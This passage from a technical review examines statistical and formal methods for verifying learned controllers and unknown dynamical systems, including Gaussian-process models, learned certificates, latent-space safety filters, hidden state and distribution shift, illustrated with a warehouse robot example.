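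Coppola and colleagues close this gap by also assuming a known number φ(k) such that the chance of meeting a new window within k steps is at least φ(k) times the chance of ever meeting one. The bound for unlimited time is then ε/φ(k). For stable linear systems, φ follows from limits on how fast the system contracts and from the size of the region around its resting point.

In their linear example, with 81 regions and 10,000 four-step runs, they report ε = 7.45 × 10⁻⁹ with confidence 1 − 10⁻¹². This ε can't be right, because 10,000 runs support no bound below about 0.28% at this confidence. Dividing even 0.28% by φ, which is only 0.000457 here, gives more than 100%, so the runs establish nothing about unlimited time. Eleven-step runs would avoid this problem, because φ would then equal 1.

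They also tested a controller they had trained by reinforcement learning to steer an agent past obstacles to a target. From 10,000 runs of 40 steps, they collected 27 distinct windows, each 27 steps long. The automaton showed that the agent reaches the target and stays there without hitting an obstacle, with ε = 0.41% and the same confidence. This result is limited to 40 steps, and for those steps it is simpler to count the runs that passed, which also gives a tighter bound. All 10,000 must have passed, which bounds the violation probability at 0.28%. The automaton is therefore worth building only if the checker can justify extending the result to unlimited time.

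### Gaussian processes and interval probabilities

A model built instead from single transitions, by estimating how often each region leads to each other region, can misrepresent which runs are possible. Coppola and colleagues warn of this with an example in which every run from region A enters region B through one corner, and every run from that corner crashes. Transitions sampled evenly across B mostly look safe, so a model built from their frequencies wrongly suggests that runs from A can be safe.

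*Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression* (Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by bounding the worst case over each region. The method assumes that the system has no random disturbances, that measurement noise has thin tails of known size, and that the norm of the unknown dynamics, which is larger for functions that vary more sharply, stays below a known limit. The controller can be a neural network, as long as the whole closed loop meets this smoothness condition.

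The method has four steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to recorded transitions. For each state it predicts the next state μ(x) and gives a measure of uncertainty σ(x).
2. Use the norm limit to turn this uncertainty into an error bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the prediction is within β(δ)σ(x) of the truth at every state at once.
3. Divide the state space into cells and compute where the predictions send each cell.
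4. For each pair of cells, find a lower and an upper limit on the transition probability.

Suppose the predicted next states from a cell fall in the range 0.22–0.27, and the target cell covers 0.20–0.30. The predictions can be off by up to 0.02 and the actual next state will still be in the target cell. If the error is below 0.02 with probability 0.98, the transition probability is between 0.98 and 1. If the predicted range crosses a cell border, the interval is 0 to 1, which is uninformative.

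The result is an interval Markov decision process, a finite model whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within intervals. A model checker finds the lowest and highest probability of meeting the requirement from each cell, then sorts the cells into those that meet it, those that don't and those left undecided. Jackson and colleagues note that the same model can serve for LTL, but they tested it on a related logic with explicit probabilities, for which a tool already existed. A typical requirement was "with probability at least 95%, avoid region O until reaching region D", with no deadline.

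In their examples with a single set of dynamics, each starting state either passes or fails, so the 95% describes confidence in the learned model rather than the share of runs that pass.

The norm limit is a serious weakness. Jackson and colleagues propose calculating it by dividing the function's largest value by the square root of the smallest kernel value, where the kernel measures how similar two states are. The result can be far too low. For example, if a smooth function falls from 1 to −1 across an interval short enough that the kernel between the endpoints is 0.99, the formula gives about 1, but the norm is at least 14. The limit has to come from some other source, and using a Lipschitz constant only to bound the function's largest value doesn't fix the problem.

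All the tests used simulated systems with two state variables. For a linear system, 100 data points were enough to decide some cells, and with 2,000 the result was close to the one computed from the true equations. A test on a nonlinear system with 2,000 data points and a 128 by 128 grid (16,384 cells) took 91.2 hours, nearly all of it spent computing where the system goes from each cell. With four state variables, the same resolution would require 268 million cells and take about 170 years at the same speed.

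### Compressing high-dimensional systems

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, reduce the number of variables before dividing the space into cells. They train an encoder, a neural network that compresses each state into a few numbers, which are its coordinates in the "latent" space.

Compression makes the dynamics ambiguous. In one of the paper's examples, the encoder keeps only z = x + y, and the next value of z is 1.1x. The states (1, 1) and (2, 0) both have z = 2, but the next value of z is 1.1 for the first and 2.2 for the second. The latent model therefore has to predict a set of possible next points instead of a single one.

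To do this, the researchers give a Gaussian process an extra input that stands for the lost information. They take the set of predictions over all possible values of this input and widen it by an error bound. They draw an arrow from one latent cell to another whenever the first cell's widened set touches the second. The encoder has a restricted, convex form so that they can safely map goals and obstacles into the latent space. A latent cell counts as unsafe if any unsafe state might map to it, and as part of the goal only if no state outside the goal can map to it.

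A model checker then finds the cells from which every path reaches the goal without entering an unsafe cell. For general LTL formulas, each cell is labeled "certainly inside" or "certainly outside" each region, but a cell on a region's border gets neither label for that region. The formula must hold using only these labels.

Averages over five repetitions, each with a two-dimensional latent space, were:

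| System | Variables | Share of latent space verified | Time to build the finite model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decaying rotation | 3 | 100% | 8 min |
| Same, with redundant variables | 6 | 100% | 30 min |
| Same, with an obstacle | 6 | 47% | 70 min |
| Robot with a neural controller | 26 | 48% | 104 min |

The three-variable case shows a common problem with "eventually" requirements. In the original space, a slow-moving variable could stay in the same cell for a step, so the finite model built from data allowed it to stay there forever, and the model checker couldn't confirm that the system reaches the goal. The compressed version mixed slow and fast variables, which removed these false loops.

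The 26-variable robot is simpler than that number suggests. It moves in a plane among fixed obstacles, and its position determines 24 of its variables, all range readings. Reed and colleagues remark that the latent space looks like a flipped and rescaled map of the room. The result is encouraging for controllers with many sensor inputs, but it is weak evidence about a machine with 26 independent variables.

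The method also makes strong assumptions. It needs noise-free data, the full state, a norm limit like the one Jackson and colleagues use, and enough data for the networks to represent the lost information accurately. The reported confidence of at least 99.99% covers only the sampling that maps regions into the latent space. Range readings jump at the edges of obstacles, which the smoothness assumption doesn't allow. The researchers argue that their predicted sets cover these jumps but leave more cells undecided.

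### Certificates learned from runs

A certificate doesn't require cells. Suppose a coasting cart loses half its speed every second, and its speed x must eventually drop to 0.1 m/s. Let V(x) = log₂(x/0.1), which falls by 1 each second and reaches zero when x is 0.1. If the cart starts at 1.1 m/s, V starts at about 3.5, so the cart slows to 0.1 m/s within four seconds. A faster cart takes longer, but because V still falls by 1 each second, it also eventually slows to 0.1 m/s.

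To show that a system never becomes unsafe, the certificate V must be zero or less in every starting state and positive in every unsafe state, and it must never rise along a run. A run that satisfies these conditions can't become unsafe, however long it lasts.

When the system's equations are known, the checker can prove the one-step condition for all states. In *Data-driven certificate synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2026) instead learn V from recorded runs. V can be a neural network or any other function with adjustable parameters. Training penalizes every violation of the conditions on the fixed sets (starts, goal, unsafe states) and along the recorded runs. The method also counts the runs needed to determine the final V, much as Pick-to-Learn does, and computes a PAC bound from that number. It requires no Lipschitz constant, and unlike the bounds in some earlier methods, its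 bound need not grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

Their conditions apply to a finite horizon of T steps. For safety, V may rise a little at each step, as long as T such rises add up to less than the gap between its highest value in a starting state and its lowest value in an unsafe state. If that gap is 1 and T is 200, V may rise by less than 0.005 per step.

The PAC statement means that, with confidence 1−δ, V's conditions hold for T steps of a new run from the same distribution, except with probability ε. Any run on which they hold also meets the requirement. This doesn't guarantee that the conditions hold at every state. A certificate for unlimited time needs that guarantee, because a robot in service for long enough may reach the states where the conditions fail.

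Within the horizon, counting failures on fresh runs gives a bound at least as tight as learning a certificate does. The same is true for a reach tube and a single unsafe region. Rickard and colleagues give other reasons to learn a certificate, mainly that it is a first step towards designing controllers.

### When progress depends on a rare transition

*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) examines whether runs can ever establish a certificate for unlimited time. It considers Markov decision processes (MDPs) with finitely many states, where each action leads from one state to the next with fixed probabilities. The controller is given, the probabilities are unknown, and the requirement is that the system reaches a target with probability 1.

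The certificate for this is a ranking supermartingale, a function V that is never negative and that falls on average at every state outside the target:

V(s) − E[V(next state)] ≥ c, for some fixed c > 0

V can rise on an unlucky step, but it can't fall on average forever without going below zero, so the system must reach the target. In a finite MDP, such a function exists exactly when the system reaches the target with probability 1 from every state. The expected number of steps to the target is then one such function, because it falls by 1 on average at each step.

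Akshay and colleagues prove that no sample size based only on the number of states and actions and the desired confidence is always enough to learn such a certificate or to check a proposed one. An example with three states shows why. Suppose the warehouse robot drives from its start to a waiting point, where at each step it enters its dock with probability 0.0001 and otherwise stays where it is. It eventually docks with probability 1, but until the checker sees it dock, the log is also consistent with a robot that waits forever, for which no certificate exists.

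The formula for clean runs also gives the number of visits to the waiting point needed to see this transition at least once with 95% confidence:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,956

At ten steps a second, that takes 50 minutes. If the probability were one in a million, it would take 83 hours. Since the probability is unknown, no number of visits chosen in advance is sure to be enough. A rare transition into a dead end can cause the opposite mistake. If the log misses it, a faulty controller looks certain to succeed.

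Knowing p_min, a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities, solves the problem. Akshay and colleagues then estimate all the transition probabilities, compute the expected number of steps V in the estimated model, and use V as the certificate for the real system. Let B be the largest value of V, and let η be the total error in the estimated probabilities. The errors can change the average fall of V per step by at most Bη, so V still falls by at least 1 − Bη per step on average. The certificate is valid if this bound is positive.

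This is guaranteed in advance if η is below (p_min/2)ᴰ/D, where D is the largest number of steps on a shortest path to the target. The bound shrinks very quickly as D grows. With p_min = 0.1 and D = 5, this condition requires the errors to add up to less than 6.25 × 10⁻⁸.

The condition is stricter than necessary. Akshay and colleagues tested it on seven MDPs by computing V on one model and then changing the probabilities slightly to create the "real" one:

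| MDP | B | Guaranteed fall (1 − Bη) | Smallest actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle, forward probability 0.01 | 200 | −2.33 | 0.50 |
| Cycle with one 0.01 bottleneck | 82.5 | −0.65 | 0.78 |
| Cycle, forward probability 0.1 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Nearly loop-free graph | 3.1 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Grid | 5.0 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Chain | 15.7 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 100 states, one rare transition | 10,667 | −105.67 | 0.96 |

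The certificate remained valid in all seven cases, including the three where the condition failed. These changes were small and chosen by the researchers, so the test doesn't show how often a certificate learned from real samples would be valid.

The impossibility result rules out a sample size fixed in advance, but a checker who can sample from every state can instead keep sampling until the evidence is good enough. The checker can bound η statistically, compute B from the estimated model, and stop once Bη is below 1, adjusting δ to account for testing this condition repeatedly. For the grid, B is about 5, so errors adding up to less than 0.2 would be enough, and the checker would not need to know p_min. In the docking example, B is about 10,000, so the errors would have to add up to less than 0.0001. This approach often can't be used with ordinary logs, because the robot may almost never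 visit some states.

"Eventually" may also be the wrong requirement for the docking robot, which satisfies it with probability 1 but waits almost 17 minutes on average before docking. Operators who would reject that robot need a deadline in the formula, which would also let them test the requirement on finite runs.

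## When part of the state is hidden

Many of the methods above need the full state at every step. The warehouse robot's log doesn't contain it, because no sensor measures floor grip. Suppose the robot is driving at 1.5 m/s and starts to brake when a stationary person is 1 m away. On a dry floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6, it stops within 0.19 m, leaving 0.81 m of clearance. On a wet floor with a coefficient of 0.2, it needs 0.57 m, leaving only 0.43 m and breaking the 0.5 m rule. The log is the same in both cases until the robot brakes.

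### Three problems with different remedies

Missing information can affect a check in three ways:

- The requirement depends on an unrecorded variable. The operators might add the rule "never exceed 1 m/s on a wet floor". The log contains the speed but not the state of the floor, so nobody can tell from it which runs broke the rule.
- The recorded values are noisy. If distance readings can be off by 0.05 m, a run in which the robot came within 0.48 m of someone may look like a pass at 0.52 m.
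- The recorded values don't determine what happens next. From the same position, speed and distance, the robot stops 0.81 m from the person on one trip and 0.43 m away on another.

Counting passes and failures still works when identical records can lead to different outcomes. The bound requires independent runs and correct labels, and an accurate distance sensor gives correct labels for the 0.5 m rule on any floor. Grip can vary between runs like any other condition. If 2% of trips cross a wet patch and the robot fails on all of them, 299 independent trips have a 99.8% chance of including at least one failure, even if the check doesn't account for grip. The test trips only need to cross wet patches as often as ordinary trips do.

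The wet-floor rule has no labels. An oracle based on guessed labels misses an unknown share of the violations, so the observed violation rate does not bound the true rate. One remedy is to add a sensor for the test or have someone inspect the floor during each run. Another is to check a stricter rule that uses only recorded variables, such as requiring the robot never to exceed 1 m/s on any floor, wet or dry.

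Hidden grip causes the largest errors in models built from single transitions. On the wet floor, stopping takes about eight steps. Suppose the floor is wet on 10% of trips. A model that treats steps as independent learns that braking is weak at 10% of steps, so it gives eight weak steps in a row a probability of 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. The real probability is one in ten. Methods that calibrate one score per run keep their guarantee, because the score reflects the whole stop, but they need wider margins.

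### Noisy readings of every variable

*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* extends its method, CDDR, to noisy readings. The extension still assumes a sensor for every state variable, and it requires a known threshold ε that the noise exceeds at any one step with probability at most α_v. Without such a limit, any reading would be consistent with any state.

The method fits and calibrates its model on the readings as if they were states. It then widens the sets by ε twice, because the reading of the starting state is noisy and because the sets have to cover the true states instead of the readings. Over a horizon of N steps, the guaranteed coverage falls from 1 − α to

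1 − α − (N + 1)α_v

since the noise could exceed ε at any of N + 1 moments. The confidence is still 1 − δ.

The researchers tested this on their five-variable linear system over five steps, with α = 4% and another 1% for the noise, which makes α_v about 0.17%. For three kinds of noise with the same variance, ε was 0.0020 (uniform), 0.0041 (Gaussian) and 0.0078 (a distribution with heavier tails), so the variance alone doesn't determine ε. The sets contained all the test states in 20 repetitions.

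The requirement is much harder to meet for the warehouse robot's 200 steps. To keep the noise term at 1%, the checker must find an ε that only one reading in 20,000 exceeds. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 independent comparisons with a more accurate instrument, such as motion capture. But the proof only requires the noise to stay below ε throughout a run, so 299 runs with motion capture are enough. The checker can record the largest error in each run and use the largest of those as ε.

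### Replacing a hidden variable with a history of outputs

Past readings can sometimes supply a missing variable. Take a linear system without noise, with state x, input u and recorded output y:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), y(k) = Cx(k)

The system is observable if its inputs and outputs over a finite number of steps always determine its state. With n state variables, this is true exactly when the matrix made by stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n.

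The coasting cart from earlier loses half its speed every second. Give it a motor command u, and let p be its position and s its speed:

p(k+1) = p(k) + s(k)

s(k+1) = 0.5s(k) + u(k)

If the log contains only positions, one reading gives no information about the speed. Two readings do, because s(k−1) = p(k) − p(k−1). Substituting this into the equations removes the speed altogether:

p(k+1) = 1.5p(k) − 0.5p(k−1) + u(k−1)

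A cart that coasts from 0 to 2 m in one second will be at 3 m one second later and at 3.5 m one second after that.

A log of speeds is not enough to determine a cart's position, however long the log is. Two carts that start a metre apart at the same speed and get the same commands produce identical speed readings forever.

Using a history also combines the noise from several readings. If each position reading can be off by up to 0.05 m, the three readings in the formula can contribute errors of up to 0.05, 0.075 and 0.025 m, or 0.15 m in total.

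Floor grip multiplies the effect of the brakes, so this linear definition doesn't cover it, but the same idea applies. Once the robot has braked for a step or two, its loss of speed reveals the grip. But it has to choose where to start braking while it is still cruising at a steady speed, and no history of steady cruising is enough to work out the grip.

### Reachable sets for the outputs

*Transformer-Enhanced Data-Driven Output Reachability with Conformal Coverage Guarantees* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies the matrix zonotope method to histories of inputs and outputs, instead of states, when A, B and C are all unknown. It assumes a linear, observable system with a known number of state variables and a known bound on the combined noise in the history formula. If the data are varied enough and the sets for the first few outputs are correct, the later sets contain every output the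 system can produce.

These sets can be very large. The test system had five state variables, one input and two outputs, so the model has to use 15 past values and the current input, compared with six numbers if the states were recorded. For one choice of sensors and 50 data points, the average widths of the sets were:

| Step | Spread of simulated runs | Set from the true equations | Guaranteed set from data | Calibrated transformer |
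|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.254 | 0.451 | 3.298 | 0.680 |
| 7 | 0.232 | 0.443 | 4.558 | 0.689 |
| 8 | 0.219 | 0.442 | 6.256 | 0.729 |

The sets in the last column are smaller, but they are not guaranteed to hold for every run. The researchers trained a transformer, a network that predicts the next item in a sequence, on guaranteed sets that they had shrunk to fit past outputs. They then widened its predictions by conformal calibration on 200 runs, with a target of 95% coverage. The widened sets covered all the test runs they evaluated.

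That guarantee is an average over calibration sets, and it has two other limits. First, the widths come from a separate margin for each step, so the 95% doesn't hold for all five predicted steps together, though Zhang and colleagues also prove a version with one margin for the whole run. Second, they evaluated only runs whose first five outputs fell inside the starting sets, so a checker should count any other run as undecided.

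A standard method that fits a single model and ignores the remaining uncertainty produced an unstable model for two of the three sensor choices. In those two cases, its sets were narrower than the spread of the simulated runs, so they must have missed some runs.

### Bounding the state from noisy outputs

If the requirement concerns the state, sets of outputs aren't enough. *Set-based State Estimation for Unknown Dynamical Systems from Noisy Output Data* (Pantazis and Chong, 2026) bounds the state without recordings of it or an assumed form for the dynamics. At each step, a linear program uses the inputs so far to fit a box around the outputs. The method then keeps every state that could have produced an output in the box, given the noise.

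With a stated confidence, the guarantee bounds the probability that a new run's states leave the sets or that the sets exceed a learned size limit. This bound is the sum of a scenario-optimization bound for the outputs and a bound for the noise. The guarantee requires the noise to have a known limit or a known distribution. If the distribution is known, 10,000 simulated noise sequences are enough to bound the noise term at about 0.09% with 99.99% confidence.

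However, the checker must know the matrix C, and C must have rank equal to the number of state variables, so that a single noise-free reading would determine the whole state. Pantazis and Chong prove that if the rank is lower, the estimated set is unbounded unless something else limits the possible states. For the cart with only a position sensor, the method puts no limit on the speed, because it doesn't combine readings from different moments. It can therefore handle noisy readings but not hidden grip.

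The test used a simulated nonlinear system with two state variables over 15 steps. One sensor responded weakly to the state, so an error of 0.014 in its reading meant an error of 0.1 in the state. As in CDDR, noise is counted twice, and even a perfectly predictable state would have a set about 0.57 across, while the region of starting states was only 1.2 by 0.9. Increasing the number of runs from 500 to 2,000 lowered both the observed violation rate and the bound on it.

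### Reachability from camera images

A camera image contains thousands of pixel values and no explicit state variables. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, compute reachability on a compressed version of the image:

1. Train a world model on recorded images and actions. Its encoder compresses an image into a list of numbers, the latent state z. Its transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.
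2. Label the recorded images as safe or failed, and train a classifier ℓ(z) that is negative for failures.
3. Use reinforcement learning inside the world model to approximate a value function:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(next z) }

V(z) is the lowest margin the robot will encounter if it always takes the best action. If the margins will be 0.6, 0.2 and −0.1 even with the hardest braking, then V is −0.1 from the start and failure is already unavoidable. The states with negative V form a backward reachable tube, which *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) defines as the set of states from which the system eventually fails under any policy.

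A positive V shows only that some policy could avoid failure, not necessarily the one under test. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use V in a safety filter, which replaces the controller's action with a backup action when the predicted next state has a low value. To check the controller itself, one would replace the maximum over actions with the action the controller picks.

They first tested the filter on a simulated car whose true unsafe set they could compute. V labelled 0.3% of states safe when they were unsafe and 2.1% unsafe when they were safe. From 250 starts where the car could still avoid an obstacle, the backup policy did so in 240. They then tried two tasks with a robot arm:

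| Task | Failures without the filter | Failures with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm lifts a block without toppling its neighbours | 18 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Real arm lifts an open bag of Skittles, weak policy | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Same, strong policy | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

These are large improvements, but four failures in 15 runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 51% at 95% confidence. Three of the four failures spilled only one Skittle. The filter worked with Skittles bags of other colours but did not prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues think that the encoder represented the new bags as similar, but that the transition model couldn't predict how they would move.

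### What the camera cannot show

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, gave a robot arm two tasks in which an ordinary camera misses something important. In one, the arm had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax passed 72 °C. The filter failed in 17 of 20 trials with only the ordinary camera, but never failed when a thermal camera was added. The researchers could count the failures in both cases because they took their labels from the thermal camera. A checker that counts failures must observe the relevant variable, even if the controller does not.

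In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. A spill is easy to see once it happens, but, as with the hidden grip, the camera can't show beforehand whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for over half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake only once.

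Kim and colleagues suggest measuring what fraction of the uncertainty about the safety label a sensor removes. For the wax, they estimated 22% for the ordinary camera and 80% for the thermal one. Plain accuracy doesn't reflect this difference well, because a classifier using the ordinary camera was right 87% of the time, although its balanced accuracy was only 63%. Training the world model with thermal images made the robot safer but more cautious, even when it later had only the ordinary camera.

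Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) explain in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that a filter gives the same answer for any two situations with the same latent state. A better encoder can recover details that the first one dropped, but not details missing from the image. If dry and wet floors look identical to the warehouse robot, a filter that prevents late braking on wet floors must also prevent it on dry ones.

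One way to estimate how many safe actions a filter must refuse is to group similar latent states and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If 200 of 1,000 safe transitions are in such cells, any filter that gives one answer per cell must refuse at least 20% of safe actions to refuse all the recorded unsafe ones. In a visual navigation task, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels had the lowest overlap of three designs, and its filter refused the fewest safe actions.

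They also calibrate the filter's threshold on held-out unsafe actions, so that it accepts a new unsafe action with probability at most δ. For δ = 5%, this takes at least 19 unsafe examples, which could be dangerous to collect on a real robot. The bound applies to one action at a time, so if the controller proposes ten unsafe actions during a run, the ten bounds add up to 50%. Refusing an action helps only if the backup policy keeps the system safe, which the proof assumes.

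### When the world model's predictions are wrong

A world model can make confident predictions about situations it has never seen. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car drives into an unsafe region missing from the training data, and the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place. The paper's filter, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state and treats strong disagreement between them as a failure to avoid.

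UNISafe was tested on a simulated arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack, from 1,000 random starts. The arm failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with the earlier filter by Nakamura and colleagues, and 20% with UNISafe, which left the task unfinished in another 8%. A variant that also reacted to ordinary randomness failed slightly less often, in 18% of runs, but left 28% unfinished.

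Seo and colleagues set the disagreement threshold by conformal calibration on familiar runs. This limits how often the filter flags familiar transitions by mistake, but not how often it misses unfamiliar ones, which is the more dangerous error.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows how such a miss can happen. Cao and Bansal trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' predictions still agreed because they were all wrong in the same way, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next image. When the error grows, their filter considers a wider range of possible next states and uses the lowest value of V among them. With this change, the filter acted early enough to steer the car around the obstacle.

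They also made 480 runs in which a real robot arm replayed recorded movements to throw a tomato into a bin. When the model received delayed images, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other filters. But this kind of filter can react only after a prediction has gone wrong. For the warehouse robot, the first large error would appear when it brakes on the wet floor, which may be too late.

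Their guarantee covers prediction errors, not failures. With the settings from the real-arm test, there is at least a 75% probability that the error exceeds the filter's allowance in at most 45% of time steps, plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. A collision could easily happen in those steps. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method gives no formal safety guarantee, and that backup actions can make new runs differ from the calibration runs.

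### What holds for the real robot

Latent-space reachability computes a safe set using a learned world model, failure classifier and value function. Any of these can be wrong, so the set may include unsafe states. Nakamura and colleagues say that their implementation lacks formal assurances for this reason. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) makes the same criticism of learned latent certificates in general, and proposes a planner that calibrates both the safety classifier and the margin for prediction error. Such calibration can support a probability bound for runs similar to the calibration runs, but it can't supply information that is missing from the images.

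To bound the real robot's failure probability, a checker can freeze the controller and its filter together and count failures on fresh runs. Earlier runs without the filter don't count, because the filter changes the closed loop. The failure labels must come from an oracle that measures the relevant variable, such as the thermal camera in the wax task, not from the latent classifier under test. The bound holds however poor the world model is.

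## When conditions change after the test

Suppose the warehouse robot completes 299 test runs in June without a violation, so its violation probability is at most 1% with 95% confidence. By December the floor near the doors is often wet, the staff have got used to the robot, and engineers have retrained its policy. The June bound is still correct for the closed loop tested then, but these changes have produced a different one.

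### Five ways a pass stops applying

| What is different | Assumption that fails | Sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions | New runs come from the same distribution as the test runs | Start positions, loads or times of day in service don't match those in the test |
| A real plant instead of a simulator | The tested plant is the one in use | The same recorded actions produce different motion in the simulator and on the robot |
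| A retrained controller | Nobody changes the controller after the test | The new policy picks different actions for recorded inputs |
| People who react to the robot | People behave in service as they did in the test | People's speeds and distances drift from month to month |
| Runs that depend on one another | The runs are independent | Failures or low margins cluster by day, place or robot |

The bound covers people's reactions to the robot if real people walked around it during the test, because their reactions were part of the closed loop. It fails if a simulator replayed fixed walking paths, or if people later change their habits because of the robot. For example, staff who have seen it stop many times may start cutting in front of it.

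Dependence between runs can weaken the bound more than it seems. Suppose the 300 runs took place over ten days, 30 a day, and the condition of the floor each day decides whether the robot fails. The checker then has only ten independent observations, and ten days without a failure only bound the share of bad days at 26%. Lindemann and colleagues explain that conformal methods need only exchangeable runs, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, which is a slightly weaker condition than independence. Brakes that wear out over the test violate that condition too.

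When a test has no violations to compare, the robustness margins are a better place to look for signs that conditions have changed. If the median clearance falls from 0.9 m in June to 0.7 m in December, something has changed, even if every run still passes.

### Two corrections to the bound

If no run is more than w times as likely in use as in testing, the violation probability grows at most w-fold. Adding up the probabilities of all the runs that fail gives

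V_use = Σ P_use(run) ≤ Σ w · P_test(run) = w · V_test

With w = 3, a test bound of 1% becomes a bound of 3% in use, at the same confidence. Keeping the bound in use at 1% requires a test bound of one third of a percent, which takes 898 clean runs instead of 299.

The other correction uses the total variation distance d, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. "The run violates φ" is an event, so

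V_use ≤ V_test + d

Suppose 2% of the test trips crossed a wet patch and 10% do in winter, with nothing else different. Wet trips are five times as likely as before, so w = 5 and the bound rises from 1% to 5%. The distance d is 8%, which gives a looser bound of 9%. Suppose instead that 1% of trips go through a new aisle that didn't exist during the test. No finite w covers those trips, but d is 1%, which gives a bound of 2%.

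### Why w and d are hard to establish

In the wet-floor example, both numbers came from knowing how often the floor is wet. When the cause of the shift is unknown or unrecorded, the checker has to estimate these numbers from runs.

The ratio w is largest for runs that were rare in testing, which are also the runs with the least data. If a forklift crosses the robot's path in three of 300 service runs and none of 300 test runs, the ratio could be 2 or 200. Small differences also multiply over a run. If each of a run's 200 steps is 1% more likely in service than in testing, the whole run is 7.3 times as likely.

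Data can show that d is large. If a classifier flags 30% of service runs and 10% of test runs as "service", d is at least 20%, apart from sampling error. But a classifier that finds no difference may have missed one, so this result doesn't put an upper limit on d. For a single requirement, only the difference between the two violation rates matters, and measuring that means testing under the new conditions anyway.

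Both numbers can also overreact to harmless changes. In one experiment from *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023), a simulated robot arm picks up a box that starts at a random point in a 20 cm square. The researchers then moved the square by 1 cm in both directions. Some new starts lie outside the old square, so w is infinite. The distance between the two sets of starts is 9.75%, enough to turn a 1% bound into almost 11%, although a centimetre probably makes little difference to the arm. (The study left out runs in which the arm failed to place the box, so its guarantee doesn't cover those failures.)

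Retraining the policy causes an even bigger problem, because the new policy's actions usually differ at least slightly from the old ones at every step, so hardly any old run can recur exactly. For whole runs, w is then infinite and d is close to 1, so neither correction helps.

Some methods estimate a ratio for each run instead of using the worst one. In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) learn STL formulas from data and weight the conformal step by the estimated ratio, using a small set of deployment runs, so that runs resembling those in deployment count for more. This is less conservative than a worst-case correction, but the guarantee depends on the estimated ratios being accurate.

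### Robust conformal prediction for STL

In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) build the correction for d into conformal prediction. Partway through a run, a network predicts the rest of the run, and the score is again how far the prediction overestimates the robustness. To keep coverage at 1 − δ after a shift of up to d, they choose a margin that covers about 1 − δ + d of the calibration scores.

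If the shift d reaches the allowed failure probability δ, no finite margin is enough. A 99% target therefore tolerates only shifts below 1%, and a shift of 0.9% raises the number of calibration runs needed from 99 to 999.

The paper's main experiment simulated five drones flying through a field of obstacles. One drone had to avoid the ground and the obstacles and reach its goal within 120 time steps. At step 50, the network predicted the rest of the flight. The drones flew at a reference speed of 6 in the calibration runs and 5.9 in the test runs. This slowdown of under 2% produced an estimated d of 17.2%. For an 80% target, the method had to use the 14th-largest of 500 calibration scores as its margin, rather than the 100th-largest.

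Over 50 repetitions, coverage with the correction was centred above 80%. When the drones also had to stay in contact with a ground observer, coverage without the correction fell short of 80%.

Coverage can fall close to the worst case. In a further test with a 70% target and an estimated d of 21.7%, the margin covered about 92% of calibration scores. With one of three prediction networks, it covered only 69% of the 100 test runs. That is within sampling error of the target, but the shift had cancelled all the extra coverage meant to allow for it.

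Measuring d on the scores helps, because only the scores affect the margin. In an F-16 example, the standard deviation of the random noise in the height grew from 3 feet to 3.5. Over a run of 106 height readings, the distributions of the readings before and after the change are about 74% apart, far too much for an 80% target. The estimated distance between the score distributions was only 14.2%.

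Zhao and colleagues estimated d for the drones from 500 runs at the new speed, but only to validate the method. With that much data, the correction is unnecessary, since 14 runs at the new speed are enough to calibrate an 80% bound directly with 95% confidence. They suggest treating d as a safety setting, as engineers do in robust control, which is sensible as long as nobody reports the result as a guarantee for a shift of unknown size.

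### From a verified simulation to a real robot

In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) combine training and testing in one loop. They start with a small region of starting states that, according to an approximate model, a linear controller can handle. They train a neural policy on that region and test it on random simulated scenarios. They add any failures to the training set and restart verification from scratch. Once the policy passes, they enlarge the region and repeat.

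A pass means, with 99% confidence, that the probability of a violation is at most 1%, which requires at least 459 scenarios without a violation. The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the mathematically certified ones for a pole on a cart and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. These ratios compare volumes over 4 and 12 state variables, respectively, and both are equivalent to stretching the certified region by a factor of about 1.57 in each dimension.

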